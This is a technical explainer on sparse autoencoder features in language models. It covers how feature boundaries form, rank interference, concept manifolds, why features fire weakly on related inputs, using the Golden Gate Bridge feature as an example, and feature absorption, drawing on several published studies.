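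The SAE can still capture the concept in the last row with two features, one that fires below 3 and one that fires above 7. A rule that accepts an input when *either* feature fires would work, and so would a $k$-sparse probe that adds their values. The sum, $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-7)$, is positive on the outer clusters and zero on the middle one. A dense linear probe on the raw activation would fail here because, like a single feature, it draws a flat boundary.

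These theorems establish whether suitable features could exist if someone chose their weights freely. In a small sample they nearly always could, for the same reason that a dense probe with more weights than examples can fit almost any labels. Training may still not produce such features.

### Detection, separation and approximation

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three standards for a unit. A unit *detects* a concept if it fires on all the members, except for a set with zero probability. This is perfect recall, but it is a weak standard because a feature that fires on every input detects every concept. A unit *separates* a concept if it also does not fire on any non-member in the data. *Approximation* covers the whole activation space, including regions without data, and its error is the probability that the unit misclassifies a test point drawn from a chosen distribution.

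On the line, the feature that fires below 3 separates the low cluster perfectly. It also fires at 2.5 and at −50, where there are no inputs yet, so it approximates the cluster poorly. If a new kind of text had activations around −50, the feature would fire on it, because a half-space extends forever in one direction. The analyst couldn't have predicted this from the feature's perfect precision on the existing passages.

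A unit can approximate a concept arbitrarily closely only if the concept is convex, ignoring differences that have zero probability. Even then, the unit may need many features, as a polygon needs many sides to look like a circle. For a smooth, rounded region in $r$ dimensions, Zhang and colleagues show that the error of the best unit of $m$ features shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-2/(r-1)}$. Halving that bound takes twice as many features in 3 dimensions, 32 times as many in 11 dimensions and about $10^{15}$ times as many in 101 dimensions.

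Combining features greatly increases the number of possible descriptions. A dictionary of 1,000 features contains 499,500 pairs. But most of those pairs will be useless, because their features rarely fire together or their overlap corresponds to nothing in particular.

### When features compete

A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest scores, so a feature's boundary depends partly on the scores of other features. Zhang and colleagues call it rank interference when a feature with a positive score is dropped because other features score higher.

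They give an example with three features and $k=2$, which can be shifted and stretched to fit the three clusters above. The scores at position $x$ are $z_1=1$, $z_2=(x-1)/2$ and $z_3=(9-x)/2$.

| Position | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | Does feature 1 fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low cluster) | 1 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 (middle cluster) | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 9 (high cluster) | 1 | 4 | 0 | Yes |

Feature 1 has the same score everywhere, but it fires on the outer clusters and not between 3 and 7, where both competing features score higher. It therefore isolates the concept that no single ReLU feature could. Someone who looked only at when it fires might describe a sharp and rather odd concept, although its score doesn't distinguish the clusters at all.

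Rank interference can improve a boundary or damage it, depending on whether the inputs it removes are false alarms or members. Zhang and colleagues found a damaging case in Gemma 2 2B, using features for the first letter of a word. They looked at words on which the letter feature was silent while a narrower feature fired, a pattern known as absorption. With $k=20$, the letter feature had a positive score on 85% to 96% of these words, compared with 2% to 12% for a random feature. When $k$ was 80 or more, most were not near misses, since the letter feature's median rank was between 500 and 2,900. When a TopK feature is silent, its score before the competition is therefore worth checking, because it may still carry information about the concept.

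### What trained SAEs do

The theorems don't determine which boundaries training produces. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ranked features by their F1 for a concept and required the best one, two, three or more to fire together. They report the score for whichever number of features did best, so it can't be lower than the best single feature's score.

The first experiments used clusters of points in a plane. For a cluster on the outside, a single ReLU feature reached an F1 of 1. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single feature in one SAE scored 0.405, and seven together scored 0.887. With TopK, the best single feature scored 0.441, and three together scored 0.958. These are the best of ten training runs, and the scores varied considerably between runs.

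The surrounded cluster behaves as the hull conditions predict. One flat boundary is enough to separate the outer cluster, but in another of the ReLU SAEs the best single feature scored only 0.475, while three features together scored 0.996. So a cluster can need several features either because of how the data is arranged or because the dictionary is poorly aligned.

The same thing happened with photographs. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from DINOv3, an image model, for the ten classes of the Imagenette dataset. A linear classifier could separate one class, a freshwater fish called the tench, from everything else with an error of about 1 in 100,000, so a nearly perfect flat boundary exists. But in one ReLU SAE, the best single feature for tench scored 0.446, and five together scored 0.768. A single feature in a TopK SAE reached 0.98.

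The linear classifier was fitted using the labels, and its error was measured on the same data, so the comparison favors it. Still, the image model and the photographs stayed the same, and changing the SAE took the apparent boundary of "tench" from very ragged to almost clean, so the raggedness in the first case came from the SAE.

The improvement was much smaller on sentences from Yelp reviews, where the concepts were the star ratings. Three ReLU features raised F1 for one-star sentences from 0.541 to 0.590. The labels may be partly responsible, since each sentence was given the rating of its whole review, and a one-star review can contain sentences that don't reflect the rating, such as one about parking.

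Of the 15 classes in the two datasets, 13 had their best ReLU score with several features, but 12 had their best overall score with a single TopK feature. This fits the rank interference account, since a single TopK feature gets extra boundaries from the features it competes with. It also means a feature with a simple name may depend on many others for its boundary.

Requiring more features to fire doesn't always help. In very sparse SAEs, it typically lowered F1 because the features covered different parts of the concept and their overlap missed most of it.

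An SAE's geometry can make concepts look related in ways that they aren't in the data. In a test with partly overlapping clusters, none of which was a subtype of another, the regions found for inner clusters contained 92% to 95% of their outward neighbours, while the regions for outer clusters contained 70% to 73% of their inward neighbours. A half-space that opens outwards and covers an inner cluster also covers whatever lies beyond it, which probably explains the difference. An analyst might mistake the inner concepts for general categories and the outer ones for special cases.

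### Concepts that lie on a curve

The concepts so far have been clusters with an inside and an outside, but some concepts vary continuously. A model may arrange the values of such a concept along a curve or surface, which researchers call a manifold. Days of the week, for example, can form a circle. An informal note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes how this can fit with the idea that concepts are directions. The circle has infinitely many directions, one for each point, and none is special. Moving outwards along a direction makes that day more intense, and moving around the circle changes the day. To test whether the circle is truly continuous, the note suggests checking whether the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday.

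In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curves of this kind for days, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the positions in between.

An SAE could represent a circle with a small, fixed group of features whose decoder directions span the circle's plane. Every point on the circle would then use the same features in different proportions. Alternatively, each feature could cover one stretch of the circle, an arrangement Bhalla and colleagues call tiling.

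Tiling is possible because a flat boundary cuts a circle along an arc. Take a circle of radius $r$ and a feature pointing at angle $\theta_0$. The feature fires at angle $\theta$ when

$$r\cos(\theta-\theta_0)>c$$

where $c$ is its cutoff. With $r=1$ and $c=0.9$, it fires within about 26° on either side of $\theta_0$, so seven such features would cover the circle with roughly one day each. With a cutoff of 0.991, each arc would be about 15° wide and the circle would take 24 features. The circle is the same in both cases, and only the number of features has changed.

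The arcs also depend on the radius. If a day's activation is twice as strong ($r=2$), the feature with cutoff 0.9 fires within about 63° of its direction, a range that includes the centres of both neighbouring days. At $r=0.5$ it never fires. A "Tuesday" feature would then miss weak Tuesday activations and fire on strong Monday ones, even if the model kept the days perfectly distinct.

Competition between features avoids this problem. If two features have encoder directions of equal length and no bias, the one closer in angle to the activation scores higher at every radius, because $r$ cancels from the comparison. The border between them therefore depends only on angle. Bhalla and colleagues found a matching pattern when they trained five kinds of SAE on the same layer of Llama and coloured points around the days by whichever feature fired most strongly. The TopK SAE divided the space by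 angle, while the ordinary ReLU SAE divided it along straight lines. Their picture shows where one feature overtakes another, which needn't be where either stops firing, but it is direct evidence that the shape of a boundary can depend on the type of SAE.

None of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues tested represented the curves compactly. The SAEs needed many more features than each curve has dimensions, and these features overlapped and were partly redundant, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. Most of the SAEs represented years with some features for the decade and others that fired every ten years, following the last digit. A feature that fires on 1987, 1997 and 2007 makes sense as part of a group that represents the year, though it makes little sense as a period on its own.

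Bhalla and colleagues looked for such groups by fitting a statistical model of which pairs of features tend to fire together or exclude one another. On three known curves, this method grouped the features much better than comparing their decoder directions did. They regard the method as a workaround, since features with mixed roles make the groups less distinct.

Tiling could also use up the dictionary. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of features covered the circle. They then modelled an SAE that assigns each new feature wherever it reduces the loss most. In this model, dividing a common curve more finely can reduce the loss more than representing a rare concept for the first time. In one simulation with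 a single curved concept, an SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts, so the curve took about 97 million features.

That simulation used deliberately simple assumptions, and Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. Tiling largely disappeared when the points varied in radius as well as angle, so if real concepts vary in intensity like this, the waste may be modest.

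Tiling means that a feature's edge may fall in the middle of a concept. For example, a feature that fires from Tuesday to Thursday doesn't show that the model has a boundary between Thursday and Friday, because the next feature may take over there.

### Measuring a boundary without an SAE

One way to check whether a ragged edge belongs to the SAE is to examine the activations directly. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, starts with two concepts and finds pairs of activations, one from each, that lie closest to each other across the divide. For a pair $(\mathbf{a}_+,\mathbf{a}_-)$, the direction across the boundary is

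$$\mathbf{n}=\frac{\mathbf{a}_+-\mathbf{a}_-}{\lVert\mathbf{a}_+-\mathbf{a}_-\rVert}$$

Walker then fits one vector to agree as closely as possible with all these directions. The usual alternative, a concept activation vector, comes from the weights of a linear classifier, and those weights can often be rotated a fair amount without the classifier making more errors.

In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, moving an activation along the boundary vector nearly always raised the score for the target digit more than moving it along the classifier's vector did. Both vectors had less effect where the boundary between two digits was more complex, as expected, because a single direction summarises a winding boundary less well than a flat one. In a larger image model, later layers yielded fewer close pairs, so the vectors there were based on less evidence.

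The fitted vector gives the boundary's orientation but no cutoff, so it doesn't determine which inputs fall inside. The separate directions may be more useful. If they mostly point the same way, a flat boundary probably fits the two concepts, and a feature with an irregular edge between them is probably a poor match for the model. If the directions vary, the boundary may be curved. But nearby activations also differ in ways unrelated to either concept, which alone would scatter the directions.

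## What does weaker activation on related inputs show?

Treating a feature as either firing or silent ignores how strongly it fires. Features often fire strongly on clear examples of a concept and more weakly on related inputs. Interpreting the weaker activations as the edge of the concept assumes that strength measures how well an input fits the concept, but it could measure several other things.

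### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known example is a feature in the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The feature fires most strongly almost entirely on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It fires more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions, and seems to do the same on other San Francisco landmarks. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

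Claude 3 Opus rated the feature's activations from 0 to 3 by how well the feature's description matched the text. A score of 2 means the description is only loosely related to the text that activated the feature, or fits something nearby. A score of 1 means it is only vaguely related to the passage, or fits a part further away. The strongest activations all matched the description well, and the scores fell as the activations weakened.

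The two middle scores combine distance in meaning with distance in the text. A token could score 1 because the passage is about something faintly like the bridge, or because the bridge came up two sentences earlier. Only the first case would suggest that the feature extends to related things. To tell the two cases apart, a judge would have to score what the passage is about separately from where the feature fires in it.

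Templeton and colleagues scored three other features in this way and found the same decline. They chose all four because they were easy to describe, so the gradients of other features may be harder to interpret. One of the four fires strongly on transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Its weak activations include mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

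### The median activation

The feature's name is questionable because it describes the strongest activations, and weak ones are much more common. An early criticism of the paper was that, by its own rubric, the Golden Gate Bridge is irrelevant to the text at the feature's median activation. Someone who knew only that the feature had fired would usually be wrong to conclude that the text was about the bridge.

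Templeton and colleagues expected very weak activations to mean little, and reported that rounding small values down to zero can improve precision without making the reconstruction much worse. They also argued that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, so precision matters most for those.

The criticism and the reply are compatible, because they weight the activations differently. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times, 900 times at strength 1 on unrelated text and 100 times at strength 10 on the bridge. The bridge's share of the feature's activity depends on what we add up:

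| What we add up | Bridge | Everything else | Bridge's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of activations | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Strength | 1,000 | 900 | 53% |
| Squared strength | 10,000 | 900 | 92% |

Counting firings is the right measure if any firing is treated as a detection. Squared activation strength is closer to what matters for reconstruction, because removing a feature's contribution moves the reconstruction by a distance proportional to the feature's activation strength, and the loss uses squared distance.

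Neither total shows how the model uses the weak values. For example, a later layer might respond to weak activation of the bridge feature only when a travel feature is also active. The weak values would then do something that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" doesn't describe. The rounding result doesn't rule this out, because a small change in the reconstruction can still matter to the output. A better test would set only the weak activations to zero and measure how much the model's predictions get worse.

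The criticism is right about what an observer can infer when a feature fires. A more accurate name would include an activation range, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge, above half of maximum activation".

### Falling precision without a graded concept

Precision would fall with strength even if the concept had a perfectly sharp edge. Suppose that each token either concerns the bridge or doesn't, and that 1 token in 100,000 does. On other tokens, the feature's score before its cutoff varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. On bridge tokens it varies around 6 with the same spread. If both distributions are normal, the odds that a token with score $s$ concerns the bridge are given by

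$$\ln\frac{P(\text{bridge}\mid s)}{P(\text{other}\mid s)} = \ln\frac{1}{99{,}999} + 6s - 18$$

The first term reflects how rarely the bridge comes up, and the rest is the evidence from the score. The chance that the token concerns the bridge is 0.4% at a score of 4, 62% at 5, and 99.8% at 6.

Each token in this example is either about the bridge or unrelated to it. The chance that a token is about the bridge rises with its score because unrelated tokens rarely score high, but they are so common that they make up most of the tokens at lower scores. A score of 4 is strong evidence for the bridge, since it is about 400 times as likely on a bridge token as on another token, but 249 out of 250 tokens with that score are still unrelated to the bridge.

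So the fall in rubric scores is weak evidence that the concept has degrees. The subjects of the weak activations are better evidence. Many of the real feature's weak activations are on other bridges and landmarks, and false alarms like those in the example would not explain this, because they would be on random subjects.

### Five explanations and how to test them

Templeton and colleagues list five possible explanations for weaker activation on related inputs, without choosing between them: confidence, closeness to the central cases, imperfect dictionary learning, interference and a slightly wrong description.

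If activation strength represents the model's confidence that the bridge is present, it should increase with the evidence. A passage that begins "We walked across the bridge as the fog came in" could be about many bridges, so the feature should fire weakly at first and more strongly once the passage mentions San Francisco. It should hardly fire at all on a passage that is plainly about Alcatraz, the island prison in the same bay.

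If activation strength represents closeness to the central cases, the Alcatraz passage should activate the feature moderately, however clear the passage is, and more strongly than a passage about the Eiffel Tower would. An odd but unmistakable reference to the bridge, such as a mention of the bridge authority's payroll, might also activate it less than a postcard description would. If strength represents confidence instead, the payroll mention and the postcard description should both activate it strongly.

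A text about Alcatraz makes a later mention of the bridge more likely, so weak activation there could still reflect the model's confidence that the bridge will come up. The analyst could control for this by comparing passages in which the model gives the words "Golden Gate" the same low probability. If the feature still fires more on Alcatraz than on the Eiffel Tower, closeness to the bridge is the better explanation.

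The strength alone can't separate these two explanations, just as a weak Tuesday and a strong Monday can activate a Tuesday feature equally. Ignoring the bias, a reading of 5 could come from a weak representation of the bridge, with length 5 along the feature's direction. It could also come from a strong representation of something else, with length 10 at an angle of 60° to that direction, since $10\cos 60^\circ = 5$. The second representation also has a component of $10\sin 60^\circ \approx 8.7$ at right angles to the feature. If other features pick up that component and fire on Alcatraz, the weak bridge reading probably comes from a clear representation of a different landmark.

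Weaker activation on related inputs may come from imperfect dictionary learning, with the model separating the bridge from its neighbours and the SAE's encoder failing to. If so, a dense linear probe trained on the same activations should distinguish the bridge from other landmarks more clearly than the feature does. The weak activations should also change between SAEs trained on the same model, while the strong ones stay the same. The probe is the less decisive test, because a model can represent two landmarks as both different and related, and a probe would separate them whether or not the encoder is at fault.

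Interference comes from overlap between the model's own directions, so it should depend on how strongly the other concept is present. If the feature's encoder direction has length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with the other concept's direction, that concept adds 2 to the feature's reading at strength 10 and 1 at strength 5. With a cutoff of 1.5, the feature fires only in the first case. If interference is the cause, subtracting the other concept's direction from the activation and running the encoder again should make the weak firing disappear. Any concept with the same overlap should also interfere, including tractors or tax law, so weak firing on a mix of unrelated subjects would be evidence of interference.

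Interference and closeness can't always be separated, though. A model may give related concepts overlapping directions *because* they are related, so that what it learns about one partly carries over to the other. The overlap between Alcatraz and the bridge would then both cause the weak activation and store the relationship. Finding out whether the overlap helps the model requires changing the activation and watching the output.

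Finally, the description may be slightly wrong, in which case the weak activations would share a theme that a better description would include. For the transit feature, through-holes look like a mistake under "transit infrastructure" but fit quite well under "openings and routes that something passes through", which also covers tunnels, bridges and wormholes. A revised description should score better on new passages that activate the feature weakly, without scoring worse on those that activate it strongly.

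As with "don't stop", the analyst also needs passages of text that fit the new description but might not activate the feature. If "openings and routes" is right, the feature should respond to a needle's eye and a mountain pass. If it responds to neither, the new description covers the through-holes only because it is too broad.

More than one explanation could be true of the same feature. Similar bridges might activate it moderately because they are close to the central case, while the faintest activations might come from interference. Pooling all the weak activations would hide this difference, so an experiment should sample different ranges of activation strength separately.

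### Strong signals on a few tokens

A token can also give a weak reading when the concept is clearly present. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied concept vectors, which are directions built from labelled examples. They scored each text token or image patch by the dot product of its activation with the vector.

Most of these scores were poor evidence. In a set of photographs with labelled surfaces, only about 40% of the patches that contained a concept scored higher than 98% of patches from images without it, even at the best layer. Yet most images that contained the concept had at least one patch that scored this high. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the vectors for "animal" and "person" both gave fairly high scores to the same region, but only the "animal" vector gave any extreme scores.

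This suggests a simple way to detect a concept, which is to ignore everything except the highest score in the input. Goldberg and colleagues compared it with averaging the scores over all tokens and with asking the model directly whether the concept was present. These are the F1 results for Llama 3.2 11B Vision, a Meta model from 2024, on two sets of photographs and one of texts labelled for emotions:

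| Dataset | Highest score | Average score | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (photographs) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

They then varied the threshold. For most concepts, F1 peaked when only the top 5% to 10% of the tokens containing the concept passed. A lower threshold included more of these tokens but also too many that didn't contain the concept.

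Their explanation is that attention, the operation by which a model moves information between tokens, widens the gaps between scores. They consider an attention head that both reads and writes along the concept's direction. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, one pass through the head gives

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda\sum_j \alpha_{ij}s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}}$$

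Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set how strongly the head reads and writes the concept. A token with a high score attends most to other tokens with high scores, so the sum adds more to its score.

If one token in a 100-token passage scores 2, another scores 1 and the rest score 0, with $\gamma=\lambda=1$, then the scores after one pass are about 2.73, 1.16 and 0.03. The gap between the top two grows from 1 to 1.57, while the gap between the second and the rest grows only from 1 to 1.13. Over several layers, the strongest token's lead over the others keeps growing.

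Goldberg and colleagues prove that high scores pull away faster whenever the scores, weighted by attention, are skewed towards the high end. With enough repetition, attention settles on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences fade, but they argue that real models have too few layers for this to happen. The proof concerns an idealised head, but they found heads partly aligned in this way for every concept in every model they studied. Disabling those heads reduced the gaps more than disabling random ones.

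If this is right, a feature can activate weakly on a token because of how the model spreads evidence over a passage. In "the Golden Gate Bridge was closed this morning", one token might carry most of the signal while its neighbours carry little, though all belong to the same reference. Ranking these tokens by activation strength would therefore not show how well each one fits the concept of the bridge.

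These results come mainly from dense concept vectors, and SAE features behaved differently. Goldberg and colleagues picked the best feature for each labelled concept from existing SAEs for Gemma and the image model CLIP. Using the highest activation still worked about as well as the best alternative, with an F1 of 0.578 on COCO against 0.579 for averaging. But F1 stayed much the same whether they included a small or a large share of the activations. They suggest that the sparsity penalty has already suppressed weak activations and shrunk the stronger ones, leaving less contrast between strong and moderate values.

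The rule of trusting only the top 5% to 10% therefore doesn't automatically carry over to SAE features. This is consistent with the Golden Gate result because weak activations reduce precision less when the concept is common. Templeton and colleagues sampled tokens from general training text, where the bridge is very rare, while Goldberg and colleagues classified whole inputs from datasets built around the concepts.

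### Do the gradients match human typicality?

Human concepts also have gradients. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example of its category each item was. In such studies, people reliably rate some members higher than others. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. If a feature's strength measures how close an input is to the concept's central cases, we might expect a bird feature to fire more strongly on robins than on penguins.

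How typical something is of a category is different from whether it belongs. A penguin is an atypical bird, but it is fully a bird. So even if a feature's activations matched human typicality judgments perfectly, they would show how the feature ranks the concept's members but not where the concept ends.

The closest evidence comes from comparing representations of whole words. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared ratings from Rosch's experiments and a 1978 study by McCloskey and Glucksberg with the cosine similarity between language models' dense representations of words. Items from the same human category tended to group together, but similarity within a category only weakly reflected human judgments of typicality. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture every aspect of how people form concepts.

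Since SAE features are supposed to be closer to human concepts than raw activations are, they might do better. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this. They placed each word in the sentence frame "This is a …", ran it through the model and recorded which features fired on the word. For words of several tokens, they combined the features from all of them. If $S(w)$ is the resulting set for word $w$, the similarity of two words is the Jaccard index, the number of features they share divided by the number that fire on either:

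$$J(w,w') = \frac{|S(w)\cap S(w')|}{|S(w)\cup S(w')|}$$

For example, if 60 features fire on "bird", 50 fire on "robin" and 20 fire on both, the index is $20/90\approx 0.22$. If "penguin" scores 0.15, the model's representation of "penguin" is further from "bird" than that of "robin" is.

In the first part of the test, they grouped all the items by similarity into as many groups as there were human categories. They measured agreement with the human categories by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. Most of their main results use Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model from 2025. At its best layer, dense activations scored 0.471 and the feature sets scored 0.421. The feature sets sometimes scored higher in larger Gemma models, reaching up to 0.444 in the 27-billion-parameter version, against 0.397 for dense activations. In Llama 3.1 8B the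 feature sets did much worse, at 0.297 against 0.429. Overall, replacing activations with features didn't bring the groupings closer to human ones.

In the second part, they ranked the items in each category by their similarity to the category's name and compared this with the human ranking. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse and 0 for no relationship. With $n$ items and no ties, it is

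$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose people order five birds as robin, sparrow, hawk, chicken, penguin, and the model orders them as chicken, robin, hawk, penguin, sparrow. The squared differences sum to 20 and $\rho$ is exactly 0.

Bolik and colleagues found that the correlations varied around zero for most categories. They stayed weak across eight models, different layers and several kinds of SAE. Crime was an outlier, with stronger correlations. Some scatter is unavoidable because two unrelated rankings of a category's 20 items will often have a correlation of 0.2 in either direction. But the correlations didn't lean consistently towards positive values, which counts against a link with typicality.

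This measure of similarity did pick up structure, so its near-zero correlations don't mean it was useless. Its rankings agreed reliably, though imperfectly, with those from the model's dense activations at the same layer. When Bolik and colleagues grouped short pieces of ordinary text by a related measure of shared features, many of the groups made sense, such as one about political conferences. The feature sets seem to reflect similarity as the model represents it, which differs from human typicality.

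The test compares sets of active features and ignores how strongly each one fires. A feature that fires at 50 on "robin" and at 1 on "penguin" counts as active on both. The sets also include features unrelated to birds, such as any that respond to the word's spelling or to its being a noun. A single bird feature could therefore match human typicality perfectly even if the overlap between whole sets was unrelated to it. So the result doesn't refute the closeness explanation for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but it removes one reason to expect agreement with human gradients.

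There is also evidence that dense representations contain more graded human knowledge than overall similarity reveals. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B examples of definitions paired with words, followed by a definition of another thing, and took the model's internal representation of that thing. With 24 examples, these representations predicted the category people assign to an object about 91% of the time. Xu and colleagues then used them to predict human ratings on scales such as how fast each animal is. The median rank correlation between predicted and human ratings was 0.817 across 52 combinations of category and scale.

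Those ratings cover properties such as speed and size, not typicality. Still, they suggest why overall similarity might miss a gradient. The similarity of "bird" and "penguin" reflects everything the model represents about both words, including speed, habitat and how often people write about them, and people's typicality judgments may depend on only some of this. The larger model and the full definitions may also have helped, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

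A direct test would measure how strongly a single bird feature activates, on average, on new passages about robins, hawks, penguins and other birds, using the same sentences for each bird. The analyst would compare the resulting order with human ratings and check that it didn't simply follow how common each word is. She would also include some animals that aren't birds. Because bats fly and penguins don't, a feature that responded to resemblance might activate more strongly on bats than on penguins. In that case no threshold would put penguins inside the boundary and bats outside it, even if the feature ordered most of the birds as people do.

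## Why does a feature stay silent on inputs that fit its concept?

With its threshold at zero, the analyst's bridge feature missed ten of the 100 bridge passages. A feature can be silent because of how its SAE divides concepts among features, so these misses don't necessarily mean that the model doesn't treat the ten passages as being about bridges. In a TopK SAE, for example, a feature with a positive score can stay silent because other features outrank it. A more general cause is the sparsity penalty, which can make the training loss lower when a feature doesn't fire on some members of its concept.

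### The word "short"

Spelling is a good test case because it is clear which words begin with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few words and their first letters, then a new word. The model had to supply the new word's first letter. They trained a dense linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word. Then they searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model, for the feature whose encoder direction was closest to each probe's direction.

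In an SAE at layer 3 with about 16,000 features, the best feature for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. The feature that fired instead responds to "short", "SHORT" and other forms of the word.

This word-specific feature's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the feature fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the main feature does on other S words, so it added a similar amount of the letter's direction to the reconstruction.

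To test whether the model relied on this, Chanin and colleagues set the features to zero one at a time. They measured how strongly the model favoured the right letter as its raw score for that letter minus its average score for the other 25. Removing the "short" feature lowered this measure by more than 6, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5.

A feature for "short" presumably carries other information too, such as the word's meaning, and losing that might have disrupted the answer. So they repeated the ablation after removing the part of the feature's direction that lay along the probe. If $\mathbf{w}$ is the feature's decoder direction and $\mathbf{p}$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, what remains is

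$$\mathbf{w}_{\perp}=\mathbf{w}-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Ablating only this remainder had no significant effect, so the model's answer depended on the small part of the "short" feature that points towards "starts with S".

This is feature absorption. The general feature is silent on "short" because a narrower feature supplies its direction instead. The probe and the ablation both indicate that the model counts "short" as an S word, so the general feature's silence is not evidence against this.

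### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the gap

Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{t}$ its direction for the word "short". Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles. If we ignore everything else, the activation is $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}$ on "short" and $\mathbf{s}$ on any other S word.

An SAE could give each direction its own feature. On "short", both features would fire at strength 1, and the penalty would be $1+1=2$. Alternatively, the "short" feature could have $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}$ as its decoder direction and fire alone. The reconstruction is the same, but the penalty is the strength of one feature multiplied by the length of its decoder direction:

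$$1\times\lVert\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}\rVert=\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx 1.41$$

For this to work, the "starts with S" feature must stop firing on "short". An encoder direction of $\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{t}$ achieves that, because it gives a score of 1 on $\mathbf{s}$ and $1-1=0$ on $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}$.

Training changes the weights gradually, so it matters whether the halfway stages are also cheaper. Chanin and colleagues describe them with a number $\delta$ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The general feature's encoder direction is $\mathbf{s}-\delta\mathbf{t}$, so it fires on "short" at strength $1-\delta$. The decoder direction of the "short" feature is $\mathbf{t}+\delta\mathbf{s}$. The two contributions always add up to the right activation:

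$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{s}+(\mathbf{t}+\delta\mathbf{s})=\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}$$

With each strength multiplied by the length of its decoder direction, the penalty on "short" is

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

Its slope, $-1+\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, is negative for every $\delta$. Each small step towards absorption therefore lowers the loss, and nothing in this simplified setting stops the process before the general feature is silent. The proof by Chanin and colleagues uses the same argument but leaves decoder lengths out of the penalty, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1.

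The saving depends on "short" always implying "starts with S". If the model often represented $\mathbf{t}$ without $\mathbf{s}$, the merged feature would wrongly add the letter's direction, and the reconstruction would be less accurate. Most S words aren't "short", so the implication doesn't hold in reverse, which is why the gaps appear in the general feature.

Bridges have the same structure, since every mention of the Golden Gate Bridge is a mention of a bridge. If a dictionary has a dedicated Golden Gate feature, its general bridge feature could be silent on those mentions. Each occurrence of the specific case adds to the saving, so the general feature may be more likely to miss common, well-known members than obscure ones. Gaps may therefore appear well inside the concept as well as at its edge.

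### Absorption in artificial data

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial activations made from four concepts whose directions were at right angles to one another. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all four. The researchers then allowed one concept to occur only when a more common one was present. The common concept's feature stopped firing whenever the rarer concept appeared, and the rarer concept's feature added both directions to the reconstruction. The other two features stayed accurate.

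The SAE had one feature for every concept, so a shortage of features can't explain the result. The only change was that one concept now implied another.

In a second version, the strength of the common concept varied a little, as it probably would in a real model. This produced partial absorption:

| True strength, general concept | True strength, specific concept | General feature fires at | Specific feature fires at |
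|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The merged feature adds the two directions in a fixed ratio, so it can't follow changes in one of them alone. The general feature fires weakly to make up the difference, and below some strength it doesn't fire at all.

In the second row, the general concept is fully present, but its feature fires at about a fifth of its usual strength. Weak activation therefore does not always mean that an input is a borderline case of the concept.

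Absorption can also occur when the specific concept doesn't always imply the general one. When 5% of the specific concept's occurrences came without the general one, the general feature fired at 0.67 on inputs with both, compared with 1.00 when its concept occurred alone. Absorption also appeared in a variant of TopK, which has no penalty on how strongly features fire. Because only a few features can fire at once, representing two concepts with one feature leaves room for another.

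### Measuring absorption

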